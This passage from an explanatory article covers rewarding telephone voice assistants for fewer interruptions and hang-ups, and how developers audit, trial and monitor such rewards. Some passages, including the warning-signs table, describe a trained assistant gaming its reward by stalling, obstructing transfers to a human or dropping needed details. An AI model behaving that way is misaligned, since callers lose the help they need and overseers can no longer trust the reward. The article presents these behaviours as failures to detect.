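- A reader sees a whole message at once and can skip to the useful part, while a caller has to wait for it. Text chat therefore has no equivalent of an interruption rate that grows with every second.
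- BlenderBot's users came to chat, so a longer conversation could be what they wanted. Few people ring a parcel line for company.
- Someone can leave a chat window open and never return, which is even harder to interpret than a hang-up. A caller has to end the call, and a telephone system can time it to the word.
- Hearts are rare, at one message in 1,000, while callers might interrupt a long reply in three calls out of ten. A telephone developer would collect feedback much faster, and could push the assistant much further in the wrong direction before anybody noticed.

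Feedback is also harder to recognise on a call than in text, because the speech recogniser may mishear it. Even in text, when Liu and colleagues asked a language model to find feedback in complete chats, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked were correct.

### The case for learning from callers

Callers do value brevity. Ruth and Joan both cut off words they didn't need, and SpeechCycle's fault line did better without its long introduction. An assistant that ignored interruptions would keep making regular callers listen to instructions they already know. In the example with two answers, the interruption penalty does no harm if a resolved call earns 10 points and the developer can tell which calls were resolved. The penalty would then favour the shorter of two replies that resolve the same number of calls, as most callers would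 want.

Users differ in how long they want replies to be, though. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarise, from past chats, what 5,000 ChatGPT users seemed to want. In these summaries, 36.0% of users preferred concise replies, 49.9% preferred expansive ones, and the rest had no clear preference. The shares would probably differ among people listening on a telephone, but a single penalty on length would still serve some callers at the expense of others.

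Noisy reactions have also improved real systems. In a live comparison, Cursor's training increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor measured these gains itself, on behaviour similar to what it had trained for. Pang and colleagues had better results with other signals from the same chats. When they favoured replies likely to draw a joyful response of at least five words, people preferred the new replies by 9.5 percentage points, and controversial replies fell by half, to 8.5%. People preferred the new replies by 12 points when the target was a response of 20 words or more, but unfriendly replies again reached 12.5%.

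Jin and colleagues learned more from users' reactions by using the text of their messages. About 27% of messages in their data retried an earlier request with added feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1.25% were praise. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using that feedback, then trained on the rewrite as the preferred reply in a preference pair. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. The resulting model followed instructions and suited individual users better than the alternatives they tested. The method lost much of its benefit without the quality filters. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* similarly has a model revise its behaviour after seeing a user's follow-up message, then trains it to behave that way from the start.

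Liu and colleagues had less success with the same kind of data. They first trained models only on whether feedback was positive or negative. One model's score on a benchmark of long, difficult questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from one collection of chats and to 24.3 with the other, although a second model improved or stayed about the same. Using the content of the feedback helped the first model on short questions but lowered its score on the difficult ones. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues didn't discard rewrites that scored below the original, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups also used different models and tests, so we can't tell from their results how much the content of feedback adds.

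A developer of a telephone assistant can apply the same idea to callers who explain themselves. When Leila broke in with "Sorry, what charge?", her question showed what the reply had left out. A language model could rewrite the reply to begin with the £12 customs duty, and the developer could pair the two versions without deciding how many points to deduct for an interruption. The rewrite would be longer, so a plain interruption penalty would probably count against it. The method is less useful for hang-ups, because a caller like Owen leaves without saying what was missing.

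## Testing the reward before and after it is used

A developer should test a reward before using it to train an assistant that answers real callers, whether the reward scores interruptions, hang-ups or rewritten replies like Leila's. The checks start with recordings of past calls, where the reward's mistakes take the least effort to find.

### Listening to a random sample

The sample has to include calls with no interruption, timeout or hang-up. In the hang-up example, 150 of the 300 unresolved calls ended in some other way, so an audit of hang-ups alone would miss half the failures. Two people listen to each call separately, without seeing its reward. They judge whether each reply was correct and complete, and why any interruption, timeout or hang-up happened.

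Raw agreement between listeners can mislead. Suppose each marks 70% of calls as good, and they agree on 85%. If they had marked calls at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64.

The developer calculates kappa, a measure of agreement, between the reward and the listeners. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If a listener rates 70% of calls as good, a reward that scores every call as good would agree with that listener on 70% of calls, but its kappa would be 0.

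If the listeners disagree with each other, the developer can't tell how good the reward is. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had at least three people judge what speakers intended at points in recorded conversations, such as to get an immediate answer or to keep their turn. Agreement was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works for any number of judges. The intention was ambiguous from the conversation so far in 38% of cases, but information about how the speaker behaved elsewhere resolved more than half of these. The speakers were talking to other people, not to assistants, but the result suggests also giving listeners the caller's earlier calls.

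Listening to the calls can't separate Ruth's first call from Owen's, so the developer should also ask some callers whether they got what they needed. Companies and agencies don't always do this for automated calls. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) examined a US government line where automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. Of the callers who answered a survey, 87% said their first contact had resolved the issue, but callers who dealt only with the automated system couldn't take the survey. Until April 2025, the agency had also counted the system's responses instead of the calls it handled.

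The auditors recalculated the agency's figures and found them accurate, but that doesn't show whether the automated answers helped. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the US tax agency, likewise wants a planned measure of resolved inquiries to show whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not just whether they reached an employee, voicebot or chatbot.

### Holding reply length fixed

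A reward can match listeners' judgements for the wrong reason. Short replies often answer easy questions, which the assistant usually resolves, so a reward that merely favours short replies will appear to favour resolved calls.

In this invented audit of 2,000 calls, the reward is −1 if the caller interrupts the main reply and zero otherwise:

| Full length of the reply | Resolved, if the caller let it finish | Resolved, if the caller interrupted |
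|---|---|---|
| Under 6 seconds | 765 of 900 (85%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Over 10 seconds | 230 of 500 (46%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| All replies | 995 of 1,400 (71%) | 355 of 600 (59%) |

The reward is higher for resolved calls only when short and long replies are pooled. Across all replies, callers who let the reply finish were 12 percentage points more likely to have a resolved call. Among short replies, letting the reply finish was unrelated to resolution, and among long replies, callers who let it finish were less likely to have a resolved call.

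A reward passes this check if resolved calls score higher than unresolved ones within each band of reply length, for the same type of request. The bands must use the length the assistant planned to speak, because using the seconds callers heard would move interrupted long replies into shorter bands. The developer can also score pairs of replies of similar length, such as the brief and evasive answers to Amir, and check that the complete one scores higher.

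### Comparing error rates between groups

A reward that is right on average may still be wrong more often for some callers. The developer should work out its noise rates separately for clear and noisy lines, callers of different accents and ages, people with speech differences such as a stutter, and new and regular callers.

The test should check whether the reward scores equally good replies lower for one group of callers than for another. A gap in average reward can't show this alone, because the assistant may really serve one group worse. In the simulated retail calls of *τ-Voice*, three commercial voice systems completed an average of 55% of tasks with clear speech, 51% with background noise and 44% with accented speech. Accents lowered the completion rate of xAI's system by 18 percentage points but Google's by only one. A reward should fall when an assistant fails callers in this way.

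Suppose listeners pick out 200 good replies on clear lines and 200 on noisy ones, and the reward marks 20 of the clear-line replies and 60 of the noisy-line replies as bad. With scores of +1 and −1, good replies average 0.8 on clear lines and 0.4 on noisy ones. The developer can improve the detector or correct the scores using the reward's error rates for each group. If the developer discarded the noisy calls, the assistant would learn only from callers with clear lines.

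The test sample needs extra calls from small groups of callers. If 5% of callers have a speech difference, a random sample of 400 callers contains about 20 of them. If the measured error rate among those 20 is 30%, the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 52%. With 200 such callers, the range would narrow to between 24% and 37%. If one in five callers with a speech difference also has a noisy line, the sample of 400 has only about four callers with both. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research in this area, reports the same gap in the published evidence, which covers accents and ages separately but includes little on their combinations or on outcomes over time.

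The log can supply line quality and experience. For age and speech differences, the developer should ask volunteers instead of guessing from their voices.

### What simulated callers can test

Simulated callers let a developer repeat the same test thousands of times without bothering real people. They are useful for testing how an assistant handles an interruption, but they can't show what it means when a real caller interrupts.

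To build the training data for SpokenUS, Lee and colleagues chose a random quarter of exchanges for possible interruptions and drew the reasons for interrupting by a fixed rule. A developer who tuned a reward on these dialogues would be fitting it to the researchers' settings rather than to the habits of real callers.

The simulator is better at finding faults in handling. Lee and colleagues measured how accurately assistants kept track of the details callers gave. With the simulated caller SpokenUS, accuracy was 24.3 points lower when the words came through a speech recogniser than when the assistant read them as text. With another simulated caller, the drop was 3.7 points. The assistants tended to accept misheard details without asking the caller to confirm them, a fault a developer would want to find before launch.

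The SpokenUS simulator does not include background noise, echoing rooms or poor phone lines, so the developer has to add these to test for false barge-ins. People rated its conversations as more realistic than recordings of real ones (4.06 against 3.67 out of 5), so a high realism rating does not prove that a simulator behaves like real callers.

Other simulators are more cooperative than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start, objected less often when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings than the people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the user could change an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.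 The simulated users least resembled real users who spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English, so comparing groups of speakers requires real callers.

Checking the simulator before using it may not be enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one assistant more favourable feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but none of the three sets of simulator tests detected it. A developer comparing an old policy with a new one could therefore choose the worse one, even with a simulator that had passed all three.

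### A randomised trial

After these checks, the developer can train a new policy and try it on real callers. The developer randomly assigns each caller to the old or new policy for the whole trial. The main outcome is the share of callers who make contact again about the same matter within 14 days. Callers who hang up at the greeting or ask for an agent still count in their assigned group.

Repeat calls can also fall because callers have given up, so the trial needs limits that the new policy must not breach:

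- the share of sampled replies that pass the completeness test for evasive replies
- the time between asking for a person and reaching one
- the number of complaints.

The developer should decide before the trial how much worse each could get before the new policy fails, even if repeat calls fall.

To find the number of callers needed, let p₁ be the repeat rate with the old policy and p₂ the rate the trial should be able to detect. The number in each group is

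n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 15% to 17%,

n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1411) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 5,270.

A standard correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers of callers raises this to about 5,370, so the developer should plan for 5,400 in each group. Detecting a rise to 16% would take about 20,600. If the system misses one repeat call in five, it measures rates of 12% and 13.6%, and the trial needs about 6,800 per group before the correction.

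A two-point rise in repeat calls is worth looking for because it can mean a larger drop in resolved calls. In the earlier example, 6% of callers with resolved calls rang again, compared with 45% of the others. At those rates, two more repeat calls per 100 mean about five fewer resolved calls.

A trial of this size is too small to reliably detect changes in rare events. If 0.5% of callers complain, each group of 5,400 will produce about 27 complaints. Even if both groups produce the same number, the new policy's true complaint rate could plausibly be 0.27 percentage points higher, an increase of more than half. The developer should therefore read the complaints as well as count them.

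### What published trials have tested

Alibaba ran a far larger trial on text chats in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the company randomly selected 647 customer-service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent while the others handled every chat themselves. The trial covered 680,676 chats, but chats handled by the same worker tend to resemble one another. If every worker handled the same number of chats and the correlation between one worker's chats were 0.01 (an invented figure), the comparison would be only as precise as one with about 59,000 independent chats. Assigning callers individually avoids most of this loss of precision.

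The Alibaba trial lasted 17 days, and all workers got the AI the day after it ended, so a customer from the comparison group who returned later could have been served by a worker who had the AI. On the parcel line, the developer should keep both policies running until the last caller's 14 days are over.

In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of AI phone calls to people who had left hospital, mainly to learn whether such a service was feasible. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,415 calls made by a care agent that could recall earlier conversations, to see whether calls that used more memories were longer or more satisfying. Without random assignment, a link between memory use and call length is hard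 to interpret, because a long call gives the agent more chances to mention something it remembers. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent.

None of these studies tested a policy trained on callers' interruptions or hang-ups.

### Warning signs after launch

The policy can learn new ways to raise the reward after a successful trial, especially if the developer keeps updating it. The developer can recognise some of the behaviours described earlier by looking at two measures together.

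| Warning sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interruptions and more repeat calls | Replies leave out what callers need | Apply the completeness test to recent replies, and restore the old policy if they fail |
| Fewer hang-ups and a longer wait for the answer | The assistant is stalling | Move the answer to the front and remove the hang-up penalty |
| Higher containment and more callers repeating "agent" | The assistant is obstructing transfers | Transfer callers at the first request, outside the policy's control |
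| A rising reward and unchanged listener ratings | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward | Stop training and listen to the highest-scoring recent calls |
| More calls left out of the reward | The assistant's failures have become ambiguous | Audit the unscored calls and include them as a separate measure |
| More repeat calls from one group only | The recogniser or the reward is failing that group | Measure the group's noise rates again |

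The developer should leave a small random share of callers, perhaps 5%, on the old policy. Snow that delays deliveries will raise repeat calls under both policies, so a rise under only the new one has another cause.

Some alarms will be false. If each of the six signs has an independent 5% chance of appearing by accident in any week, at least one will appear in about 26% of weeks. Waiting a second week for confirmation is reasonable for most signs, but not if callers can't reach a person or the assistant has stopped giving a safety warning.

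### When callers change their habits

The causes of interruptions also change as callers get used to the assistant, as some did on the Kyoto bus line. Suppose callers make 200 real interruptions per 1,000 calls at launch, of which 80 are complaints about a failed reply and 120 are to save time. The developer therefore gives every interruption a 40% chance of being a complaint. A year later, better recognition has halved the complaints to 40, and regular callers have doubled the time-saving interruptions to 240.

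The true share of complaints is now 40 out of 280, or 14%. A reward that still uses 40% would estimate 112 failures, up from 80, although the real number has halved. Training on this reward would work against the improvement that made callers confident.

New rules can have a similar effect. From January 2027, large companies in California will have to offer a simple way to reach a human agent, so people who used to hang up in frustration may ask for a person instead. The mix of causes behind both hang-ups and requests for a person would then change.

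The developer should repeat the listening audit after any major change to the policy, the recogniser or the options callers have, and every few months even without one. The new sample must come from current calls, because re-scoring the old recordings would only measure earlier callers.

### Rules on recording and reusing calls

Companies need the right to keep these recordings and the right to train on them, and having the first doesn't automatically give them the second. In California, much of the dispute is about software suppliers. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act restricts listening in on calls without consent, but a company may use a supplier's software as its own recording tool. Courts disagree about when the supplier counts as an outsider. Under the "extension" test, a supplier that works only for its client is treated as part of the client. Under the "capability" test, a supplier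 is an outsider if it could use the calls for its own benefit, even if it doesn't.

In February 2025, a federal judge applied the capability test to Google's call-centre software and let a lawsuit continue, although Google said it hadn't trained its model on the calls, according to Mondaq's *AI Voice Products Subject To California Invasion Of Privacy Claims*. Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* reports a similar ruling that August against ConverseNow, which takes orders for Domino's and allegedly uses callers' recordings to improve its voice assistant. In August 2026, a court treated the transcription company Otter.ai as an eavesdropper because it allegedly kept recordings to train its own models, according to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*. All three were early rulings that decided only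 which claims could continue.

In October 2026, the judge in the Google case dismissed claims that Google had trained its tools on calls to Home Depot, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*. Callers to three other companies had to take their claims to arbitration. National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* adds that the judge required the callers to prove, among other things, that they had not consented, so what a company tells callers about recording may decide a case.

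An ordinary parcel enquiry may still be covered by the California act, because one section applies to recordings of mobile and cordless calls even when nothing confidential comes up. A caller is suing SoundHound, which runs phone-ordering assistants for restaurants, under that section, according to Holland & Knight's *The Wave Continues To Build*.

Federal law may be more permissive. In January 2026, an Illinois court dismissed a dental patient's claim over AI transcription of patients' calls because transcription was part of the phone supplier's ordinary business. The patient has since filed a new complaint alleging that the supplier trains its models on the calls (Thomas, 2026, *When AI Answers The Phone*).

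Some of the checks carry legal risks. Developers who use voiceprints to recognise repeat callers must meet Illinois's requirements for notice, written consent and a deletion schedule, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to Braswell (2026), in *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*. Hiring outside listeners is also a risk. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!* reports that in October 2026 a court approved a $68 million settlement over claims that Google's assistant had recorded people after false activations and that Google had passed some recordings to contractors.

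The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for recording. IAPP's *Can call centers rely on legitimate interests for audio recordings* argues that legitimate interests can justify recording for training and service improvement without consent, but this is one writer's opinion. Spain's regulator advises companies to choose transcription suppliers that disclose whether they train models on the recordings or have people review them, according to Inside Privacy's *Spain’s Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription*.

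A developer should record what each caller was told and agreed to, and keep calls without permission out of the training data. If many callers refuse, those who agree may not be typical. Where the law allows, the developer can compare the two groups' repeat-call rates from ordinary call records, without using the audio.
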